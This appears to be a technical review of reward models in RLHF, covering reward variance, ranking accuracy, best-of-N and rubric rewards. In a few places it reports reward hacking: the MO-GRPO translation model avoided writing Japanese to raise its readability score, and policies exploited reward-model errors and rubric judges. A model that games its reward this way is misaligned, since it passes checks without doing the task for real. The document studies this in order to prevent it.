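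The spread of scores also determines which reward dominates when a developer adds several together, such as those for the criteria in a rubric. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model trained with GRPO to translate into Japanese raised only its readability score, first by avoiding difficult words and eventually by writing no Japanese characters at all. The paper normalizes each reward separately before adding them, so that none dominates merely because its scores vary more.

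### Reward variance

Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the responses that a particular policy is likely to write for a prompt:

$$
\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-V)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]
$$

The variance of the reward model's scores under a policy is half the average squared gap between the scores of two randomly sampled responses. If half of the policy's responses score 0.50 and the other half 0.52, the variance is 0.0001. Variance depends only on the sizes of the gaps, while ranking accuracy depends only on their signs. A reward model can therefore have perfect accuracy and almost no variance, or high variance and poor accuracy.

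The variance of the scores also depends on the policy. If a policy writes only good essays, a reward model that scores excellent essays 5 points above terrible ones will give its essays almost the same score, unless the model also distinguishes good essays from slightly better ones.

Several earlier studies found that more accurate reward models don't always train better policies. Razin and colleagues use reward variance to explain why, proving that low variance slows training no matter how accurate the reward model is.

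### The lower bound on training time

Let $t$ be the time that training takes to raise the average reward on a prompt by a given amount. That reward can be the proxy that training optimizes or the gold reward. Razin and colleagues prove that

$$
t\;\ge\;\frac{C}{L^2J^2}\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}
$$

where the variance is that of the proxy reward under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. $L$ is the maximum response length, $J$ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the model's next-token scores, and $C$ depends on the desired gain and the KL coefficient. Because of the exponent of −1/3, a thousandfold smaller variance raises the minimum time tenfold. For tabular policies the exponent is −1/2, so the same reduction raises it about 32-fold.

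The proof first shows that the gradient is small when the variance is small, and then that it stays small for some time:

1. Pick a cutoff $c$. Responses whose scores lie within $c$ of the average contribute at most $2LJc$ to the size of the gradient.
2. By Chebyshev's inequality, responses with scores further from the average have a combined probability of at most $\mathrm{Var}/c^2$. They contribute at most $4LJ\,\mathrm{Var}/c^2$.
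3. Choosing $c=\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$ balances the two parts, so the whole gradient is no larger than $6LJ\,\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$.
4. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training begins. But the gradient also drives changes in the variance, so the variance can grow no faster than $24L^2J^2\,\mathrm{Var}^{4/3}$. This means that $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$ can fall by at most $8L^2J^2$ per unit of time. The lower the starting variance, the longer it takes to become large.

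The proof assumes that every update uses the exact gradient and that the steps are infinitely small. Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples, which adds noise. The bound is also too loose to predict training times, because it divides by the square of the response length, or about 260,000 for responses of 512 tokens. It gives only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

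Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had already proved the bound on the gradient without a KL penalty, and a similar result for PPO. They tested GPT-2 and T5 models on seven text-generation datasets. In three of them, many prompts had almost no spread in rewards even though the average reward was far from the best possible, and reinforcement learning hardly raised the rewards on those prompts. Adam, the standard optimizer, didn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so low-variance prompts still contribute little compared with the others. Higher learning rates and more random sampling didn't help either. Fine-tuning on good examples before reinforcement learning worked better, because it taught the policy to write responses with different rewards. On some datasets, reinforcement learning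 after fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

In the other direction, *MMR1* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected gain from one small training step is at least proportional to reward variance. But it assumes that the squared size of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the variance, which is most of the theorem's conclusion. For a tabular policy, that multiple can be as small as roughly the probability of the rarest response, so the guarantee may be very weak. The gain is also in the proxy reward, which may not reflect quality.

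Leng and colleagues use the result to choose training prompts. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance of its reward is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a problem solved half the time but 0.0099 for one solved 99% of the time. Their method therefore favors problems with a mix of right and wrong answers. It also favors problems on which the policy tries varied lines of reasoning.

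### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues prove that, for tabular policies, a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow. In their construction, the reward model ranks all responses correctly but squeezes their scores into a range of width $1/T$. The standard deviation of the scores is then at most $1/T$, so the minimum training time grows in proportion to $T$, which has no upper limit.

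A policy can improve even when its reward model gets almost every pair wrong. One such reward model gives a score of 1 to a single response with a high gold reward and ranks the rest in the wrong order, all with low scores. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. If the KL penalty isn't too strong, the gold reward still rises by the desired amount, in a time inversely proportional to how often the starting policy writes the favored response.

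This doesn't mean ranking errors are harmless, because the inaccurate reward model is still right about the one response that training ends up favoring. "Fast" is also relative, since any particular long answer starts with a tiny probability. A neural network may do better, because making one good answer more likely also affects similar answers. The theorem leaves this out because it assumes a tabular policy, which learns about each response separately.

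The same approach shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose that responses P and Q are equally good. One reward model gives P a score of 1 and everything else −1, while the other does the same for Q. If a policy writes P 20% of the time and Q once in a million times, the reward variance is 0.64 under the first reward model and 0.000004 under the second. The minimum training time is 400 times longer with the second. The second reward model is better for a policy that often writes Q but almost never P.

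### Experiments with Pythia-2.8B

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model that they first fine-tuned on example answers. They used ArmoRM for the gold reward. They used 33,135 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset to train reward models and another 8,284 to train the policy.

The experiment used six reward models. Five were trained models that differed only in where their comparisons came from. The response pairs were on-policy (sampled from the starting policy) for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts. For the remaining prompts, the pairs were UltraFeedback's responses from other language models. The sixth reward model was perfectly accurate because it used the gold reward, but its scores were divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This kept the order of the responses on those prompts and almost eliminated the gaps between them.

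| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
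| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers trained the policy with RLOO, sampling two responses per prompt. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Early in training, for the first couple of epochs (each covering half of the training prompts), one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

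After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy, and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94, was the average of variance and accuracy on both on-policy and off-policy pairs. This makes sense because variance helps the policy change, and accuracy helps those changes increase the gold reward.

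These correlations come from only six reward models, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 correlation would run from about 0.07 to 0.98. The low correlation for on-policy accuracy also depends on the artificial reward model. The experiment shows that accuracy alone isn't enough. But variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained models in the same order, so we can't tell from those models which property matters more.

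The researchers repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B. In one version they fine-tuned it on UltraFeedback's preferred answers, in another they used a different gold reward model, and in a third they changed how they normalized the rewards. These are the correlations after one epoch:

| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | On-policy accuracy and gold gain | Variance plus accuracy and gold gain |
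|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Variance consistently predicted how fast the proxy reward rose. Its link with the gold reward was much weaker in all four Pythia-1B experiments than in the first experiment, but the combined measure did well in all but one. There, the five trained reward models had very similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, so differences in variance could explain little.

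A reward model that scores on a larger scale would have a higher variance, so the researchers divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over all prompts and responses. A variance of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the total variance was between responses to the same prompt, and the rest was between prompts. ArmoRM's 0.256 means that most of its variance was between prompts, which doesn't affect the policy gradient. A reward model could get a low variance in this experiment just because it scores physics answers far above poems, even if it separates two physics answers well.

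That explanation appears incomplete, because larger updates did not solve the problem. Razin and colleagues report that the trends stayed the same when they changed the learning rate or, in preliminary tests, multiplied all rewards by a constant. They point out that larger rewards also amplify the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples. In a further check, shown in the last row of the table, the researchers rescaled the rewards so that every reward model had the same average variance for responses to the same prompt. The original variance still predicted the proxy gain, but its correlation with the gold gain was only 0.28.

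### When accuracy catches up

The advantage of high variance doesn't last. With longer training, the gold reward levels off sooner when the policy is trained on an imperfect reward model than when it is trained on the gold reward itself, and may fall as the policy exploits the reward model's errors. Reward models with good off-policy but poor on-policy accuracy were especially prone to this. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached the same gold reward at a lower KL divergence from the starting policy.

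The policy therefore learns faster at first with a high-variance reward model. Razin and colleagues argue that this early period matters because developers usually run policy gradient training for only a few epochs. Accuracy matters more in longer runs or those without a strong KL penalty.

When accuracy was too low, high variance didn't help even early in training. In a second set of experiments, the researchers used four public reward models to train six policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters for two epochs. For every policy, the reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance, and its own score rose the most. But it ordered only 64% to 68% of on-policy pairs correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the others. It never produced the largest gain in gold reward, and it produced the smallest for four of the six policies.

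For the three smaller policies, the researchers ran the experiment with both RLOO and GRPO. The table shows the gains in gold reward:

| Policy | Algorithm | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | RLOO | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-1B | GRPO | 0.080 | 0.101 | 0.067 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RLOO | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 |
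| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 0.279 | 0.274 | 0.281 | 0.290 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | RLOO | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GRPO | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.159 | 0.150 |

With RLOO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best reward model for Llama-3.2-1B but gave the smallest gain for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. This supports the theorem that the best reward model depends on the policy, although many of the other differences are within the variation between runs.

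The two Llama policies also illustrate why close responses are a problem. The researchers fine-tuned the first themselves, while Meta had already trained the second, the Instruct version, to follow instructions. Reward variances were 0.50 to 0.64 for the first and 0.26 to 0.34 for the Instruct version, whose answers to a prompt were apparently more alike in score. With RLOO, the Instruct version gained less than half as much gold reward as the first, though it may also have had less room to improve.

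### Whether GRPO's normalization removes the effect

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so low variance might not affect it. The GRPO runs don't settle this because they cover only the public reward models. They leave out the perfectly accurate model with low variance, which would have been the clearest test.

The formula suggests that GRPO would have trained almost as if it had the gold reward in that test. The artificial reward model divides all scores for a prompt by 1,000, which also makes the group's standard deviation 1,000 times smaller, so the two changes cancel. The cancellation isn't always exact, because many implementations, including the version that Leng and colleagues give, add a small constant to the standard deviation. If the scores are so close that the constant is larger than their standard deviation, the advantages stay small.

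The runs are weak evidence that normalization compensates for low variance. Switching from RLOO to GRPO raised the gold-reward gain of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the policy with the lowest variances, by 28% to 43% with all four reward models. Llama-3.2-1B gained about as much as it had under RLOO with three of the reward models and less with the fourth, and Pythia-1B gained less with all four. But the policies differ in other ways, and normalization also changes the size of the updates, so a different learning rate might have had a similar effect.

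With GRPO, training against RM-Gemma-2B again produced the largest rise in the training reward model's own score, for all three policies. That isn't evidence that variance still speeds up learning, because the same change in a policy raises the average score more under a reward model whose scores are further apart. The researchers' settings suggest that these runs also sampled two responses per prompt, in which case each update used only the sign of the gap.

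Normalization can widen the gap between two scores, but it can't add information about which response is better. A reward model may give close scores because its scale is compressed or because it can't distinguish the responses, and the scores alone don't show which. In the first case, dividing by the standard deviation recovers a useful signal. In the second, it turns the model's uncertainty into large policy updates.

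GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's scores also gives every group about the same influence on the policy, however close its scores are. Without it, groups with wide gaps dominate, and reward models tend to rank those groups most reliably. Llama 2's reward model, for example, was much less accurate when two responses were close in quality than when one was clearly better. The division therefore shifts weight toward the comparisons that a reward model is most likely to get wrong.

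How to train a reward model with more useful variance is still an open question. Razin and colleagues suggest encouraging larger margins between preferred and rejected responses, as Meta did for Llama 2, or combining several reward models to make similar scores across all responses less likely. Either method can also widen the gaps between equally good responses, which pushes the policy to change without improving quality.

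### Best-of-N needs only the right order

The gaps between scores don't affect best-of-N sampling, which uses only their order. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, since it gives the highest score to the response with the highest gold reward in every set of candidates. Their artificial reward model, from which the policy learned slowly, would do as well as the gold reward in best-of-N.

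The same is true when developers fine-tune a policy on the winners of best-of-N, because the scores only determine which responses enter the training data. A reward model with reliable rankings but tiny gaps may therefore be more useful for selecting responses than for policy gradient training. A developer who tests a reward model only with best-of-N also can't tell whether its variance is too low for RLOO or PPO.

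## Which ranking errors do the most harm

Ranking errors do the most harm among the highest-scoring responses. Best-of-N and policy training both favor these responses, so misordering them changes what users see. Misordering low-scoring responses usually matters less because few of them reach users. Ranking accuracy misses this difference because it counts every misordered pair as one error, whether the two responses are among the policy's best or its worst.

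### How optimization concentrates on high scores

The training objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution. The penalized reward of a response is $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, and at the optimum it must be the same for every response. Otherwise, moving some probability from a response with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the policy. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$
\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}
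$$

When $\beta$ is 0.05, a reward lead of 0.05 points multiplies the ratio of a response's probability to its rival's by 2.7, and a lead of 0.5 points multiplies it by 22,000.

Suppose the starting policy writes the three answers about Schrödinger's cat equally often. Their scores were 4.48 for the correct answer, 4.47 for the one with a wrong word, and 4.66 for the longer wrong one. The optimal policy would then write the longer wrong answer 95% of the time and the correct one less than 3% of the time. Swapping the scores of the two lower-scoring answers would change each one's share by only half a percentage point.

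### The theorem in *Chasing the Tail*

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use this solution to compare errors in different parts of the quality range. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Training reaches the optimal policy exactly.
- The gold rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gold reward of 0.9 then means that a response beats 90% of what the starting policy writes, and the average gold reward equals the win rate against that policy.
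- The proxy reward is a function of the gold reward alone.
- The proxy rewards are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the reward model can put responses in the wrong order but can't compress or stretch the scores.

The last assumption fixes the reward variance, so the theorem isolates the effect of order. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on $\beta$ and not on the reward model's errors. The trained policy's expected gold reward is then a weighted average:

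$$
\int_0^1 w(u)\,g(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}
$$

Here $g(u)$ is the gold reward of a response with proxy score $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight that optimization gives it. When $\beta = 0.05$, the top 10% of scores get 86% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 0.005%.

The table applies the formula to six reward models. An untrained policy would have an expected gold reward of 0.5.

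| Reward model's ranking | Pairs in the right order | β = 0.2 (KL 0.65) | β = 0.05 (KL 2.0) | β = 0.01 (KL 3.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Worst 10% reversed | 99% | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Top 10% reversed | 99% | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Top half reversed | 75% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Top 10% correct, the rest reversed | 19% | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Worst 1% scored above everything else | 98% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

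Reversing the order of the worst 10% of responses misorders as many pairs as reversing the top 10%, but only reversing the top 10% lowers the gold reward. The reward model with the top half reversed also produces over-optimization. The gold reward rises from 0.5 to 0.63 under mild optimization, then falls back toward 0.5 as $\beta$ shrinks, even though the reward model doesn't change.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that ranking the best responses correctly is enough to guide training. The fifth row supports this only when optimization is strong. At a KL divergence of 0.65, that row's reward model makes the policy slightly worse than it was at the start, because the policy still puts much of its probability on responses that the reward model ranks in reverse order.

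### High scores and high quality

The last row of the table shows that the "high-reward region" has to be defined by proxy scores rather than quality. Ranking the worst 1% of responses at the top does far more harm than reversing the order of the top 10%, even though the error is about the worst responses. Reversing the order of the worst 10% was harmless only because those responses kept their low scores.

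The assumption that the proxy depends on gold reward alone is the least realistic of the four. It implies that equally good responses always get equal scores, but the longer wrong answer about the cat outscored the shorter one with the same error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score more realistically, as the gold reward plus noise plus a bias that depends on features such as verbosity and sycophancy.

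The same formula covers such errors if $g(u)$ is replaced with $Q(u)$, the average gold reward of all responses with proxy score $u$. Suppose the reward model puts 1% of the starting policy's responses at the top because they have some feature, regardless of their quality, and ranks the rest correctly. If those responses are of average quality, the expected gold reward is 0.87 with $\beta$ at 0.05 and 0.68 with $\beta$ at 0.01. So the concentration on high scores doesn't depend on Zhang and colleagues' assumption, but the shape of $Q$ near the top depends on which features the reward model favors and how common they are.

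Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study the same curve for best-of-N, where the expected gold reward is

$$
\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du
$$

and $u$ is the percentile of the proxy score. With 64 samples, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. They prove that a larger N can lower quality only if $Q$ turns downward somewhere, meaning that higher-scoring responses are worse on average.

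Whether true quality eventually falls under stronger optimization depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If a score is true quality plus an independent error, and extreme errors are very rare (as in a normal distribution), the highest scores still indicate the best responses. If extreme errors are more common, a very high score mostly reflects a large error, and best-of-N eventually does no better than a random choice. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a similar result for training with a KL penalty. Extreme errors seemed to be rare enough to avoid this problem in the two public reward models they tested, but they note that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

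Without independence, even normally distributed errors can do harm. If the errors are largest for bad responses, the highest scores go to bad responses with lucky errors. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this case, the reward model ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly and quality still fell as N grew. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this happens for answers that are either right or wrong. If right answers have a mean score $\mu_c$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong ones have a lower mean $\mu_w$ but a larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

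$$
N^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)
$$

With means 1 point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, that takes about 3,000 samples. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5 instead, it takes about seven samples.

Such failures seem to be uncommon among actual reward models, at least with small N. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 stored responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. In one of them, choosing the program that Nemotron-340B scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program 7.6 percentage points less often than choosing at random. Ordinary ranking accuracy and accuracy at the top were about equally good at predicting where a limit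 on N would help. Poor overall ranking and failure at the top mostly occurred together in this sample, although a reward model can in theory rank well overall and still fail at the top. With 32 responses per prompt, however, the test can't detect failures confined to the top 1%.

### Rubrics that separate great answers

A developer who wants to improve how a reward model ranks the best responses needs examples of excellent responses, which the starting policy rarely writes. Stronger models can supply them, but a reward model trained on such text may learn its style instead of its substance. Zhang and colleagues argue that rubrics avoid this problem because each criterion is relevant to quality.

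In their method, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. It then sees two responses with the current rubric, identifies what distinguishes the responses, and adds or revises criteria accordingly. To repeat the revision, the researchers score all candidate responses with the new rubric and give GPT-4.1 the top two.

One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and pain near the eye, and asked for a diagnosis. Two answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro named a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric added a criterion that the answer should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer did. With this and other changes, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

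The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini to check the criteria and the usual weighted share as the reward. They varied the responses used to refine the rubrics. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "great and diverse" ones from 16 strong models. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model built on the same base. The first four columns give the policy's win rates, and the last two its scores on benchmarks with rubrics by experts:

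| Training | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance | HealthBench | PRBench-Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 4.1% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 17.2% | 17.4% |
| Fine-tuning on great answers | 35.9% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 26.0% | 30.0% | 22.2% |
| Rubrics from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 29.1% | 26.9% |
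| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 31.6% | 28.4% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 33.5% | 29.6% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 35.1% | 30.2% |

The order of the last five rows is almost the same in every column. Comparing one good pair with one great pair tests the theory most cleanly, because only the quality of the responses differs. The great pair won by 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points. With about 1,000 test prompts, sampling alone makes each win rate uncertain by up to 3 points, so the consistency across columns is better evidence than any single gap. Going from one great pair to four helped more in health and finance, but the experiment didn't include four good pairs, so some of that gain may come from additional rounds of refinement, whatever the quality of the responses.

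The health experiments also included scalar reward models trained on GPT-4.1's preferences. Training on pairs from the starting policy produced a win rate of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using both kinds of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score was 30.3%, almost the same as the 30.4% from the starting policy's pairs alone. The best rubrics did better on both measures. Each scalar model learned from only 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, far fewer than the largest preference datasets contain, so the comparison mainly applies to fields where data are scarce.

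### Accuracy at the top

To check whether refinement improved the rubrics where improvement matters according to the theory, Zhang and colleagues compared the rubrics' verdicts with GPT-4.1's on 1,000 training prompts. High-reward pairs came from Qwen3-8B and low-reward pairs from the untrained base model.

| Rubrics | High-reward pairs | Low-reward pairs |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
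| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Accuracy on high-reward pairs rose by up to 8.9 percentage points, compared with 3.6 on low-reward pairs. The researchers counted ties as errors, so the figures below 50% don't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing. Fewer ties could also explain some of the improvement. If the original rubrics tied 20% of the pairs, breaking those ties at random would have raised accuracy by 10 points. The better policies suggest that the new criteria were not random, but the accuracy figures alone don't separate the effect of better judgment from that of fewer ties.

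In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the original rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Policies trained with rubrics refined repeatedly on diverse responses also declined, but much later.

GPT-4.1 both proposed the rubrics and judged the policies. The researchers used one model for both roles, following the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, so that disagreement between two judges would not confound the comparison. GPT-4.1 saw only the two answers when judging, not the rubric. Even so, the win rates measure how well the rubrics convey GPT-4.1's preferences, and any bias in those preferences counts as quality. HealthBench and PRBench provide a partial check because experts wrote their criteria, but they also score answers against rubrics.

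Later work uses different judges for training and evaluation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures quality with a stronger judge from a different model family than the training judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which shares several authors with *Chasing the Tail*, uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained policy to the starting policy on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The study shows how much the earlier results could depend on the judge, but it doesn't refute them, because it used different rubrics and a different policy.

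### Harmless and helpful errors

The exponential formula describes only the policy at the end of training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study how the policy changes during training, and find that some errors make no difference and others speed up learning. They analyze a simplified setting with one prompt, exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty. In the simplest case, the policy is the tabular one from the previous section, and each response's number grows at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-V)$, where $V$ is the policy's current average reward.

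| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy learns the bad response |
| A bad response gets a middling score and is more common than the best one | Harmful: the policy gets stuck on it for a time |
| A response gets the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Harmless, unless it is the best response |
| A response that the policy almost never writes gets the wrong score | Harmless |
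| A mediocre response gets a low score and is more common than the best one | Helpful: the policy doesn't get stuck on it |

To see how an error can help, suppose the best response has a gold reward of 1 and the policy writes it 1% of the time. A mediocre response has a gold reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%. The other 69% is spread thinly over many bad responses with a reward of −1, so the average reward is −0.44. Training on the gold reward raises the best response's logit at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.014, and the mediocre one's at 0.30 × 1.24, or 0.37. The mediocre response's logit rises so much faster that the best response becomes less probable.

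The policy soon writes the mediocre response almost every time, which leaves the best response with a tiny probability. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the best response also has only a small advantage. If its probability has fallen to 0.1%, the best response's number grows about 70 times more slowly than at the start. If the proxy instead gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response is above average, and the policy moves toward it from the beginning.

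Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by the accurate reward can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. If its initial probability is $p$, training with the accurate reward takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$, while training with the altered reward takes at most order $p^{-1}$. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows very slowly, increasing only tenfold when the best response becomes ten trillion times rarer.

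Reward variance at the start of training doesn't explain this result. In the example above, the gold reward has a starting variance of 0.70 and the altered reward only 0.04, yet the altered reward leads to the best response sooner. The gold reward's variance collapses later, once the policy has settled on the mediocre response.

The result also assumes that learning one response has no effect on how the policy learns another. Shang and colleagues show that if the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning it can help, and when the two are extremely similar, a middling reward for the mediocre response may be necessary to reach the best one. If learning the two responses pushes the model's parameters in opposite directions, the delay gets worse. Partial reward may therefore be useful for a slightly flawed version of an excellent essay, but may delay learning if it goes to a safe, generic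 answer that has little in common with the excellent one.

### Counting only harmful errors

Shang and colleagues use their categories to modify ranking accuracy. In their harm-aware accuracy, a misranked pair doesn't count as an error if the rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. Suppose the average is 2.0. If the reward model gives the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 1.5, the pair is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If the scores are 2.2 and 2.5, it is an error under both. Another version gives more weight to responses that the policy is likely to generate.

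To test these measures, the researchers trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, and reward models chosen by harm-aware accuracy usually achieved more of the possible gain. Results were similar with another dataset, another gold reward model and a GPT judge. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help, so errors on improbable responses were probably not the main reason that ordinary accuracy predicts the gain poorly.

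The correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation for a single policy would have to exceed about 0.55 to be clearly different from zero. The theory may be right about which errors matter and still not provide a reliable way to choose a reward model. The measure can't identify helpful errors, because that requires knowing each response's true quality, and it ignores how far apart the scores are.

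### When partial credit gets in the way

In a second, more direct test of the mechanism, Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 points for each constraint met, while the other gave 1 point only if both were met.

When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed. An all-or-nothing reward also gives no signal if the policy never meets both constraints in the same response.

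Rubrics give partial credit by design, so they can create the same trap. A policy that easily meets the minor criteria may stop improving there, especially if the critical criterion is hard to meet. Giving credit only to responses that meet the critical criterion would avoid this, provided the policy sometimes produces such responses.

### Where the two accounts differ

Zhang and colleagues and Shang and colleagues agree that ordinary accuracy gives too much weight to errors among low-scoring responses, and that the most dangerous error is giving a bad response a top score. They disagree about whether an error can help. In Zhang and colleagues' formula it can't, because the correct order always gives the highest expected gold reward for a given $\beta$. In Shang and colleagues' analysis it can, because training on an accurate reward leads to the best policy but may take much longer to reach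 it. Accuracy therefore matters more the closer training comes to its optimum, while stopping early makes the speed of improvement more important.

The harm done by a wrong score for a rare response depends on how high that score can go. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the optimal policy makes even the top-scoring response only 20 times as likely as it was before RLHF. A response with a one-in-a-million chance stays rare, so a wrong score for it does little harm in either account. But a real reward model may score an unusual response far above all the others. At the same $\beta$, a lead of 1 point over another response would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by about 485 million.

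Shang and colleagues' guarantee for rare responses also weakens quickly as training continues. If response features have length 1 and the scoring error is 1 point, the guarantee keeps the policy within 1% of the one trained on the gold reward for one unit of training time only if the response's initial probability is below about one in a million. For two units, that probability must be below about one in 24 billion.

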